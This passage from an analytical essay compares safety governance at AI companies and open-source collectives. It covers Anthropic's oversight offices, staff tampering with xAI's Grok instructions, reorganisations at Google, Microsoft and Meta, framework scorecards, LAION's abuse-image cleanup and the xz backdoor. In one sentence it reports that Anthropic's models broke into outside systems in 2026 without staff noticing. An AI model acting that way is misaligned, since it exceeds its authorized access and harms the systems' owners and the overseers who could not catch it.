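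The Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above Anthropic's management, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. The trustees can therefore replace directors who neglect safety, but they are far removed from individual test results. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

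The offices and reporting routes are mechanistic, but Anthropic also relies on shared commitment, as an organic firm would. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an early 2026 podcast interview that he spent perhaps a third of his time or more on the company's culture, including a regular talk to the whole staff. Nobody would have needed to set aside that time in a company of twelve people.

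Anthropic's own admissions offer some evidence that the formal part works. When it published the October 2024 policy, it disclosed that it had not fully complied with the previous one. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is minor. But to find the delay, someone had to compare what the company did with what it had promised, which is possible only if the promise is in writing and includes a deadline.

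The arrangement has at least three weaknesses. First, Anthropic gave the officer's job in October 2024 to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Kaplan understood the models well, but he had to judge the safety of research he also helped lead, so the office had little independence from research. Second, the officer enforces whatever is in the policy, which has included less about stopping since Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Third, a reporting channel works only if someone has seen something to report. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in 2026 without any employee noticing at the time, so no employee could have reported it then.

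### xAI's review process

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had a written process that people could get around. In February 2025 its chatbot, Grok, briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed Grok's instructions without approval. Babuschkin said that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture.

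The second change came at about 3:15 on a May morning, when someone altered the instructions for the version of Grok that answers posts on X, Musk's social network, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that Grok's replies that week brought up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI reversed the change and said that someone had circumvented its review process for such edits. According to the statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company would publish Grok's instructions and add checks so that employees could not change them without review.

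The process was formally mechanistic, but in practice at least one person could edit the instructions of a widely used chatbot alone in the middle of the night. Most organic firms would not want to give an employee that much freedom. In February Babuschkin had explained the problem as one of culture, but a company can block a new employee's account from publishing unreviewed changes before the employee has absorbed its culture. If xAI had done so in February, the May edit would at least have been harder to make.

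Adler and Borys would call such a lock coercive, since it assumes that employees may not follow the procedure. It still seems right in this case, because a bad edit reaches every user at once and a second person can review a paragraph of instructions in a few minutes.

xAI did not say publicly who had made the May change. The answer matters, because a lock will stop a junior employee's shortcut but may not stop someone senior enough to order it opened. In that case the problem would be a lack of independence, and more formalization would not solve it.

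In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of a congressional task force asked xAI which checks it had actually enacted since May and whether any of its tests covered the risk that Grok would promote violence against Jews. xAI said that an update to the code that supplied the bot had made Grok echo users' extremist posts for 16 hours. This time the company did not describe the change as unauthorized. Requiring a reviewer for every change would therefore not have been enough unless the reviewer also had to test how the change affected Grok's answers.

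### At what size commitment stops being enough

Small companies can rely on shared commitment partly because everyone can talk to everyone. A company of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 66 at twelve people, 435 at thirty, and about 4.5 million at three thousand. Lee told Knowledge at Wharton that the most successful companies that start flat usually begin adding levels of management at about 20 or 30 employees. This is the closest thing to a threshold in the research, but it describes only when commercially successful companies added managers.

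Another group of researchers followed 167 young technology companies in Silicon Valley, starting in 1994. According to *Commitment Counts* in MIT Sloan Management Review, they sorted the founders' ideas about employment into five models, and companies that fit none of the five fell in between.

| Model | How the company controls work | How it chooses employees | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
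| Engineering | Informally, through peers | Specific skills | 31% |
| Star | Very little, relying on professional standards | Long-term potential | 8% |
| Commitment | Informally, through peers | Cultural fit | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Formal procedures | Specific skills | 5% |
| Autocracy | Close personal oversight | Specific skills | 3% |

Companies with the commitment model, which relies on strong emotional bonds between employees and the company, were the most likely to go public. This seems to conflict with the findings of Sine and colleagues, since these companies controlled work informally, but the two results could both be true. A company can give each founder a defined job and still rely on peers to see that the work gets done. The commitment group was also small, at about twelve companies (7 percent of 167), and going public is a different kind of success from performing well each year.

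Hiring for cultural fit has a drawback for safety because people who fit in well, though pleasant to work with, will often agree about what is dangerous even when they are wrong. An AI startup that hires only people who share its founders' view of the risks may have nobody who would think of a different view.

How fast a company grows probably matters as much as its size. If nobody leaves, a company that grows by a fifth in a year ends it with five veterans for every newcomer, so the veterans can pass on habits by working alongside new people, whatever the company's total size. A company that triples in a year ends it with two newcomers for every veteran, and the newcomers will learn many of their habits from one another.

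Headcount is also a poor guide to how much harm a company can do. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had about twenty employees when investors valued it at more than $30 billion in 2025. Even if twenty people share the same beliefs, one of them can still copy a model's weights to the wrong place or misconfigure a test. One person can make such a mistake in a minute and nobody can undo it, so a company needs written rules and technical safeguards against these mistakes as soon as it has something dangerous to protect. It can leave other matters, such as how researchers choose their experiments, to shared judgment for much longer.

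Founders who put off writing rules may find the later change disruptive. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) found that when leaders of young technology companies changed their model of employment, more employees left, and the departures hurt performance. The most senior employees accounted for much of the turnover, which the researchers attributed to "old guard disenchantment". Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reported that during a company's first decade, changing the model was more disruptive than replacing the founding chief executive with an outsider. Lee advises telling early recruits that the company will add managers as it grows.

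These findings complicate one of Barkett and colleagues' warning signs, the departure of safety researchers. Long-serving employees tend to leave when a company becomes more formal, and some of the new procedures may make it safer. Researchers could check for this by comparing departures among safety staff with departures among equally senior people on other teams.

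## AI divisions of large technology companies

An AI division can use the lawyers, security engineers and auditors its parent company already employs, while a startup has to hire its first lawyer, write its first security policy and find someone to check that people follow it. But the parent company also sets product deadlines, adds layers of approval and can move the division's safety staff elsewhere.

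The influence of parent companies on their AI divisions is easiest to see in security. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers. On measures to prevent model theft, Amazon scored highest, at 74 percent, and Microsoft second, at 49 percent. Both companies run large cloud computing businesses, and Amazon's framework includes nearly three pages on details such as encryption standards. Google has a cloud business too, but Google DeepMind scored only 25 percent, so a division's framework doesn't always reflect what its parent can do.

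An AI division with a rich parent company has one less reason to skip tests. Google planned to spend up to $205 billion on AI in 2026 (The Straits Times, *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, 2026), so a shortage of cash won't make its AI division rush out a model. It may still rush for other reasons. By August 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described the strain on the division. A delay helps safety if testers get the extra time, but not if researchers use all of it and managers then want the model released immediately.

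The parent company also chooses the customers. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly obtained a promise that the military would not use the laboratory's technology. In April 2026 Google made a deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology, and Axios reported that several employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal.

More approvals do not guarantee better decisions. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the guidelines. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages on children erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked. Each approver may have assumed that another had read those passages closely.

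### An organic unit inside a mechanistic company

Management scholars use the term *structural ambidexterity* for putting a loosely organized research unit inside a rule-bound company. Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman, who did much to develop the idea, saw a conflict between improving existing products, which takes efficiency and reliability, and inventing new ones, which takes experiments that mostly fail. They advised companies to give the inventors a separate unit with its own structure and culture, and to have a few senior executives connect it to the rest of the company, protect it and secure its funding.

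In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), O'Reilly and Tushman compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation in nine industries. More than 90 percent of the separate units with executive support met their goals, compared with about a quarter of the projects inside existing departments. None of the cross-functional teams or the separate teams without executive support met theirs.

The gap is large, but O'Reilly and Tushman were testing their own theory on a few dozen projects. Companies also probably give the most executive attention to projects they already believe in. A 2013 meta-analysis by Junni and colleagues found that ambidextrous organizations generally performed better, though the strength of the link varied with the industry and how researchers measured it. As with contingency theory, most of this research is about commercial performance rather than accidents.

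The theory provides for invention and sales but has no obvious place for safety checks. Safety staff face the usual trade-off between access and independence, whether they work in the research unit or for the parent company. If the research unit and the main business are connected only through senior executives, a dispute about a release goes to people who are also responsible for the product.

DeepMind was once a fairly close example of a separate unit, with its own research agenda and a London office thousands of miles from Google's headquarters. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a research team based in California. In August 2026 DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis stopped running the division and took a more strategic role. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive and has moved to California. He is also Google's chief AI architect, according to Google's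 *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

Having one person in both jobs should help Google turn research into products. But the head of the research unit now has company-wide product goals too, so the unit gives its safety staff less protection from the parent company's deadlines.

### Google's councils and the 2026 transfer

Google DeepMind used to name the groups that could review its most dangerous models. Version 2.0 of its safety framework, from February 2025, listed two councils at DeepMind, the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, and one at the parent company, the Trust & Compliance Council. On paper, this dealt with the problem of where to put reviewers by placing some in the AI division and some in the parent company.

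Stelling and colleagues noted that Google DeepMind replaced the three names with "appropriate governance function" in version 3.0, published that September. The councils may have carried on as before, but outsiders can no longer tell who is supposed to decide. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives.

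Google has also reorganized its responsibility staff repeatedly. Early in 2024 it restructured Responsible Innovation, a small team in its global affairs organization that had been its main internal watchdog on AI ethics. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Later that year Google moved other responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it explained in *Building for our AI future*.

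Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs in early September 2026, DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The move would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google worried that it would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, also reports a fear that the team would lose access.

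Whether the team became less independent depends on whom it needs to be independent from. People in global affairs don't usually answer for a model's launch date, so the team may be freer from that pressure than it was at DeepMind. But it now has a different conflict of interest. Lobbyists have to persuade governments that Google's models are safe, and a report that a model is unsafe makes that harder.

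The worry about access is more straightforward, because Google itself argued in 2024 that responsibility staff should be near the models. Other benefits might outweigh that concern; for example, a team outside DeepMind might find it easier to hold every part of Google to one standard. Google could also limit the damage by guaranteeing the team the same access to unreleased models as before and requiring the team's test results before any launch.

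### Microsoft's central office and embedded staff

Microsoft divides responsible AI work between a central office and its product divisions. The Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes a company-wide rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard and reviews the most sensitive uses of AI. Staff in the divisions help product teams apply the rules. In 2023 Microsoft said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. The rest also had other duties, which for many presumably included releasing products.

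Microsoft openly relies on procedures it already had to govern its most capable models. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only one of the twelve developers to explicitly name risk owners, which it did by delegating authority to designated senior executives. It also scored highest for internal audit, though with only 50 percent. Microsoft wrote that its framework was subject to "independent internal audit", but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed the procedure.

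A large company can also assemble reviewers whom few startups could afford. Microsoft's Copilot Health helps people explore health questions. Before releasing it in phases, the company combined clinical and safety evaluations with accessibility reviews, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

A central rulebook can fall behind the technology, and Microsoft has had to rework its Responsible AI Standard. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*, described the revision as the center of the company's changes that year. Microsoft said the new standard would make it more agile as models began to carry out multi-step tasks and work with other tools and services. Rewriting one standard is quicker than persuading every division to write its own, but every division has the same outdated rules until the central office finishes.

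The embedded staff have had less job security than staff in the central office. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles and had about 30 members at its peak in 2020. An executive had told the team that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft replied that over six years it had added people working on responsible AI in its product teams and central office. Both accounts could be true, since a company can employ more people in this work overall and still remove those who were slowing a particular launch.

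Central reviewers also depend on the divisions to bring them the cases that need review. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed it. Microsoft denied this when *The New York Times* asked in 2024, but later confirmed it.

### Meta's automated product reviews

For years, Meta's product teams could not send an update to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports on internal company documents that describe a plan to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually get an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then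 confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. However, the internal documents showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

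Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected to the plan, saying that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta evaluates them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. In Mintzberg's terms, the plan is a form of vertical decentralization, because it moves power down the hierarchy, in this case away from specialist reviewers. The privacy campaign group EPIC argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on who will use a product and in what context.

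Still, there is a reasonable case for automating some reviews. If reviewers spend most of their week on harmless changes to a menu, they have less time for a chatbot aimed at teenagers. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that automated systems could cut duplicated work, but that people needed to check them. DORA's findings on software changes also support some automation, although DORA wanted colleagues to review each change too. And human reviewers had approved the chatbot guidelines that Reuters exposed.

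The plan depends on sending the right cases to human reviewers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta makes 1,000 changes in a month, of which 20 could do serious harm. The automated system approves 900 and sends 100 to reviewers, including 16 of the 20 dangerous ones. If auditors then check a random 5 percent of the 900 approvals, they have about a 19 percent chance of finding any of the four dangerous changes the system approved. They would do better to concentrate on products for children, or on teams that had given wrong answers before.

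The plan covers updates to Meta's apps and does not show how Meta decides whether to release a powerful new model. Meta has a separate safety framework for that decision, which commits it to stop development if its safeguards fail. But the commitment applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could continue development if another company's model was already as dangerous.

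### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process.

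For each criterion, a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. It scored 0 if it didn't address the criterion and 25 if it addressed it partially, with few details. Commitments worded as "we will" counted for more than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups, another did it for governance, and two more reviewed every score.

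The best framework, Anthropic's, scored 34 percent, the worst scored 8, and the median was 18. A framework combining the best answer to each criterion from all the companies would have scored 54. The gap between common and best practice was widest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the combined best answers would have scored 75. Stelling and colleagues suggested that developers could adopt much of this from other industries, which have long had risk officers and internal auditors.

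Google DeepMind scored 12 percent for governance and Meta 15 percent, both below the median, even though large companies already have audit departments and board committees that might help them do well.

Three of the governance criteria deal with culture. The first is whether leaders clearly commit to managing risk. The second is risk culture, meaning practices that make attention to risk part of daily work. NVIDIA scored highest on it, at 75 percent, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. The third is speaking up. Anthropic and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90 percent, partly because they let staff report problems anonymously. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less.

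The table below compares five younger laboratories with six developers that belong to large companies with other businesses. G42 is in neither group because it is hard to place. xAI counts as a younger laboratory because it published its framework before SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. All figures are percentages, and each average is the simple mean of the scores above it.

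| Developer | Overall | Leadership | Risk culture | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| xAI | 16 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Magic | 11 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Cohere | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Younger laboratories, average** | **20.4** | **32.0** | **26.0** | **38.0** |
| Meta | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 10 | 10 | 75 |
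| Amazon | 18 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 25 | 75 | 10 |
| Naver | 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Large-company developers, average** | **17.2** | **21.7** | **18.3** | **14.2** |
| G42 (in neither group) | 24 | 50 | 0 | 90 |

The younger laboratories have the higher average in every column, but their overall lead of about three points depends on Anthropic. If it had scored 18 percent, the median for all twelve companies, the two groups' overall averages would have been equal. The younger laboratories' median was slightly lower, at 16 percent against 18 for the large companies.

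The gap on speaking up is larger, but it could easily be due to chance. Of the 462 ways to divide these eleven scores into a group of five and a group of six, 70 (about 15 percent) give the group of five an average at least as high as that of the younger laboratories.

The large companies score higher on the security measures that Amazon did so well on, averaging 31 percent against 21 percent. One would expect this if divisions inherit security from their parent companies, but Amazon alone accounts for most of the difference.

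### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute uses a broader method. For its July 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety tests of their models, harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The evidence came from public sources up to June 3 and a survey of the companies. The institute averaged the experts' grades and converted them to the American university scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

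Six of the nine companies are younger laboratories, if xAI still counts as one after SpaceX bought it. Their average is:

(2.66 + 2.28 + 0.88 + 0.65 + 0.47 + 0.33) ÷ 6 = 1.21

In order, these are Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The average for Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, the three in the large-company group, is:

(2.01 + 1.32 + 0.87) ÷ 3 = 1.40

This time the large companies are ahead. But moving xAI into their group puts the younger laboratories ahead, by 1.32 to 1.21. The younger laboratories also lead, by 1.86 to about 1.67, if xAI stays in their group and the comparison includes only the American companies and Google DeepMind, whose parent is American. The result therefore depends on which companies the institute included and how one classifies them.

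Scores differ much more by whether a company answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, took the top five places and averaged 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the other four. Responsible companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also supplies evidence in a company's favor, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

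The rankings also change quickly. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta was a large company throughout, so a change in company type can't explain its rise. xAI gained a large parent company between the two editions, but the index can't show whether that contributed to its fall.

According to the institute's reviewers, companies of both types (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Axios took this as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had a lasting replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

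### Documents and conduct

The two evaluations disagree sharply about xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 percent for speaking up, and only Anthropic had a higher average across the three culture criteria. The index gave xAI an F for governance and accountability, and its reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The results differ because Stelling and colleagues scored what xAI had promised in its framework. They acknowledged this limit, noting that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a safety report despite committing to share test results.

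Scoring frameworks may also be unfair to large companies. A startup might put all its safety policies in one document, while a large company is more likely to have a separate code of conduct, a whistleblower policy for all staff and an audit manual, which its AI division may not think to repeat. Meta scored 0 for speaking up in the framework evaluation, but the index's reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonably good. They instead criticized its conduct, including its enforcement of an agreement that barred someone from disparaging the company.

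The evaluators also have their own interests and views. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

Even if conduct were measured perfectly, a comparison of only eleven companies, or nine, could not separate the effect of having a parent company from the effects of other differences between them. Developers inside large companies tend to be older, have more lawyers and sell more kinds of products. Some train the most capable models in the world, while others mainly adapt or host them. They also work under different governments.

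Researchers could learn more by following one developer through a change. At Google, they could compare the year before the September 2026 transfer with the year after, counting how often the responsibility team saw a model before its launch date was set and how often the team's objections delayed a release. They would need records that only Google has.

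## Open-source collectives

Open-source collectives do much of their arguing, coding and fault reporting in public, so researchers can study how they handle hazards without asking permission, whereas Google keeps such records private. EleutherAI has trained several language models and published the data used to train them. BigScience was a one-year project, ending in 2022, in which more than a thousand researchers built the language model BLOOM. LAION, a German nonprofit, publishes datasets for training image generators.

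BigScience, EleutherAI and LAION have all needed outside money or computers. Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, and French public agencies supplied the supercomputer. EleutherAI set up a nonprofit with paid staff in 2023. Stability AI funded the development of LAION-5B, LAION's largest dataset, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). Collectives differ from companies that publish weights in employment and, according to LAION (2024), also in openness. The companies behind the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models have published weights without disclosing their training data, so outsiders can run the models but can't check what data they were trained on.

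### Working without an employer

A collective's leaders have no employees, so they can't order people to stop and have to persuade them instead. Contributors who disagree can leave or *fork* the project, which means copying it and continuing separately.

If a project's leaders ignore a hazard, worried contributors can fork the project and publish a safer version themselves, an option that employees lack. But forking also weakens every veto. If the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refuses to publish a model that failed a test, anyone else who has the weights can still publish them.

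Volunteers can fork a program on a laptop, but few can repeat a training run that needs hundreds of specialized chips, so most depend on whoever owns the chips. The operators of the French supercomputer could have stopped BLOOM's training by withdrawing access. A collective may therefore be easier to halt during training than its loose structure suggests, though a sponsor holds the power to halt it.

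Once a collective releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, because the collective can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, could replace the sycophantic GPT-4o within about a day because the model ran on its own servers. A collective therefore has a greater need to test its models before release than a company that keeps its weights private.

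### Debian's constitution

Volunteers can still give themselves rules. *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (O'Mahony and Ferraro, 2007) examines the first 13 years of Debian, a free operating system built around Linux that had more than 1,000 contributors in over 40 countries at the time of the study. The paper draws on 48 interviews, 34 election platforms and 17,317 messages from the project's mailing lists.

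At first, Debian's founder had the final say. When he left in 1996, he handed the leadership to a trusted colleague, who began calling himself president and launched a series of projects to reorganize Debian. Members resisted, and some persuaded him to withdraw from Debian's first election. His successor led the drafting of a constitution, which 357 developers ratified.

Debian's constitution created formal offices and limited their powers. Members elect a leader for one year and can recall the leader or overturn a decision by voting. A technical committee settles disputes between developers, but it can overrule a developer only if three-quarters of its members agree. These rules protect the decisions of the people closest to the code. Debian is both formalized and decentralized, and O'Mahony and Ferraro saw it as a limited form of Adler and Borys's enabling bureaucracy.

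Members turned out to want more leadership than they had said. No candidate who promised a hands-off approach ever won. On average, candidates devoted 37 percent of their platforms to organizational rather than technical matters in 1999, and 73 percent in 2006.

O'Mahony and Ferraro also compared the project's leadership team in 2003 with the other developers in a sample of 815. Leaders maintained about as many software packages as the others, but far more people used theirs. They had met an average of 43 other developers in person, compared with about ten across the sample. Each additional person met was associated with about 6 percent higher odds of being a leader. Judging by the figures, the sample contained only eight leaders, and some of them may have met so many people because they were already leaders.

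The researchers could count these meetings because Debian developers check each other's government identification in person before vouching for the digital keys they use to sign messages. From 2000, newcomers had to go through this check to join. *Managing the Boundary of an 'Open' Project*, a commentary on related work by the same researchers, reports that Debian needed such boundaries partly to keep out people who might join to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden way into a system.

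Sadowski, Sadowski-Rasters and Duysters (2007), in *Transition of Governance in a Mature Open Software Source Community*, also studied Debian and concluded that open-source communities must add governance mechanisms as they mature. But O'Mahony and Ferraro chose Debian partly because it had lasted, and they did not measure safety. Their study is good evidence that volunteers can build formal institutions, but it does not show that those institutions prevent accidents.

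### Apache's votes and sponsors' rules

Even before a project writes a constitution, a few people may do most of the work. Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2002) found that nearly 400 people had contributed code to the Apache web server, but that 15 of them wrote 88 percent of the added lines. The project made decisions by email vote.

The Apache Software Foundation, which now supports hundreds of projects, still uses votes. One qualified member can veto a change to the code by giving a technical reason. Nobody can veto a release, which needs at least three votes in favor and more votes for than against. These rules suit software that developers can repair the next day. A collective that publishes model weights should probably do the opposite and let members experiment freely with the code but make it easy for one of them to block a release.

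Yin and colleagues (2022) studied 253 young projects that had applied to join the foundation. They used software to pick out rules and norms in contributors' messages and mapped who worked with whom. A project's talk about governance tended to change along with its pattern of collaboration, but the study can't show which caused the other.

Sponsors can also bring rules. *The influence of sponsors on organizational structure of free software communities* (Esashika and dos Santos Junior, 2017) compared three Brazilian communities through interviews, documents and mailing lists. A cooperative sponsored one and a public body sponsored another. Both communities had written rules, and their leaders, who had ties to the sponsors, made the main decisions after consulting the community. The sponsors' employees or partners controlled access to the core code.

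The community without a sponsor had no written rules, as the organic stereotype would suggest, but a small core group made its decisions. This mix of informality and centralization fits neither end of Burns and Stalker's scale. Its size may explain this better than its lack of a sponsor, since the core members already knew one another in person and saw no need to write anything down. With only three cases, the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

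### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a list of more than five billion links to images on the public web, with captions. LAION had filtered it for illegal content, but its lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that there was "no guarantee" the filters had caught everything. In August 2022 someone used Hugging Face's site to flag an entry that seemed to describe pedophilia. An engineer who had worked on the dataset answered in March 2023 that the link was dead and they had removed it. Nobody seems to have been responsible for answering such reports quickly.

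After a tip from another researcher, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory systematically searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes his several methods, which included matching images against *hashes*, or digital fingerprints, of known CSAM. He started with the links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe. The search produced 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them.

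LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023. It complained that a journalist had told it about the findings only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. In software security, researchers normally warn the people who can fix a fault before telling the press, so the complaint is reasonable. But LAION had known about the risk since 2021 and could have asked child protection groups for help before it published the dataset.

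Cleaning the dataset took eight months. Child protection organizations in Britain and Canada gave LAION about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared them with existing hashes of its own images from an earlier project, so nobody needed to open an illegal image. It removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse images. If it had removed only those, anyone could have found them by comparing the old version with the new one, so LAION also removed tens of millions of other links. In the less strict of its two new versions, it removed about 65 million links, of which only about one in 29,000 was on the list of suspected abuse images.

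LAION called 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only images the organizations already knew about. Thiel's methods also found new images that outside experts verified, and a list of known images can't show how many unknown ones remain.

Openness helped Thiel find this fault because he could search the data without LAION's permission. But he also needed specialized hash lists and a partner with the legal right to verify the matches. A volunteer checking links at random would have had to look at about 2.6 million, on average, to find one of the 2,236, and viewing such images is a crime in many countries.

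The images were in the dataset because LAION collected web data on a huge scale, as companies also do, not because the project was open. Amazon (2026) told a US senator that in 2025 it had detected 1,098,047 possible instances of such material in data for its AI models and removed them before training. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 and judged the rest to be false alarms. Amazon did not state how much data it had scanned, so its rate can't be compared with LAION's, and outsiders can't inspect the data. But Amazon had staff and a routine for checking data before training, whereas Thiel thought LAION had built its original filters without consulting child safety experts.

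Openness made the harm harder to undo. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is difficult to clean an open dataset, or stop people from sharing it, when no central authority hosts it. Models that companies had already trained on the data also stayed in circulation. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion was easy to download from Hugging Face until the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn too.

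### The xz backdoor

Nobody intended the fault in the LAION case, but in 2024 an attacker put a backdoor into xz, a small open-source library for compressing data. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The library was not AI software, but AI developers also depend on many small projects whose maintainers they have never met.

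One volunteer had maintained xz since 2009. In October 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan proposed a first change. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) used 1,020 code changes, 307 mailing list messages and the project's activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to reconstruct what followed. Much of Jia Tan's work was on documentation and translations, which few people want to do and which earned trust without attracting much scrutiny.

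In the spring of 2022, other accounts began complaining that the maintainer was too slow. Przymus and Durieux think these were probably puppets created to pressure him. *a microcosm of the interactions in open source projects* (2024) reproduces his reply that his "ability to care has been fairly limited" and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports that he also said Jia Tan would have a bigger role in the future. By December 2022, Jia Tan was publishing releases and owned the project's new home on GitHub.

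The backdoor went into two releases in February and March 2024 and would have let the attacker into many Linux servers. Only eight of Jia Tan's code changes were malicious. Most of the harmful code was in files that looked like ordinary test data, and the instructions that activated it were only in the packaged releases, not in the public source code that a reviewer would normally read.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were using too much computing power. He had not been reviewing xz. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that login attempts had slowed from about 0.3 seconds to 0.8. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings about five weeks after the first bad release. By then the release had reached mostly test versions of Linux,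 and nobody is known to have used the backdoor.

In this case openness both let the backdoor in and helped to expose it. A stranger could gain control of the project through two years of useful work, without an interview or an identity check. But Freund could trace a half-second delay to someone else's software and examine the code without asking permission. A backdoor in closed software can stay hidden for longer. In 2020, attackers put one into updates from SolarWinds, a company that sells network software, and it went undetected for about nine months. Still, two cases can't establish which kind of software is safer, and Przymus and Durieux consider Freund's discovery lucky.

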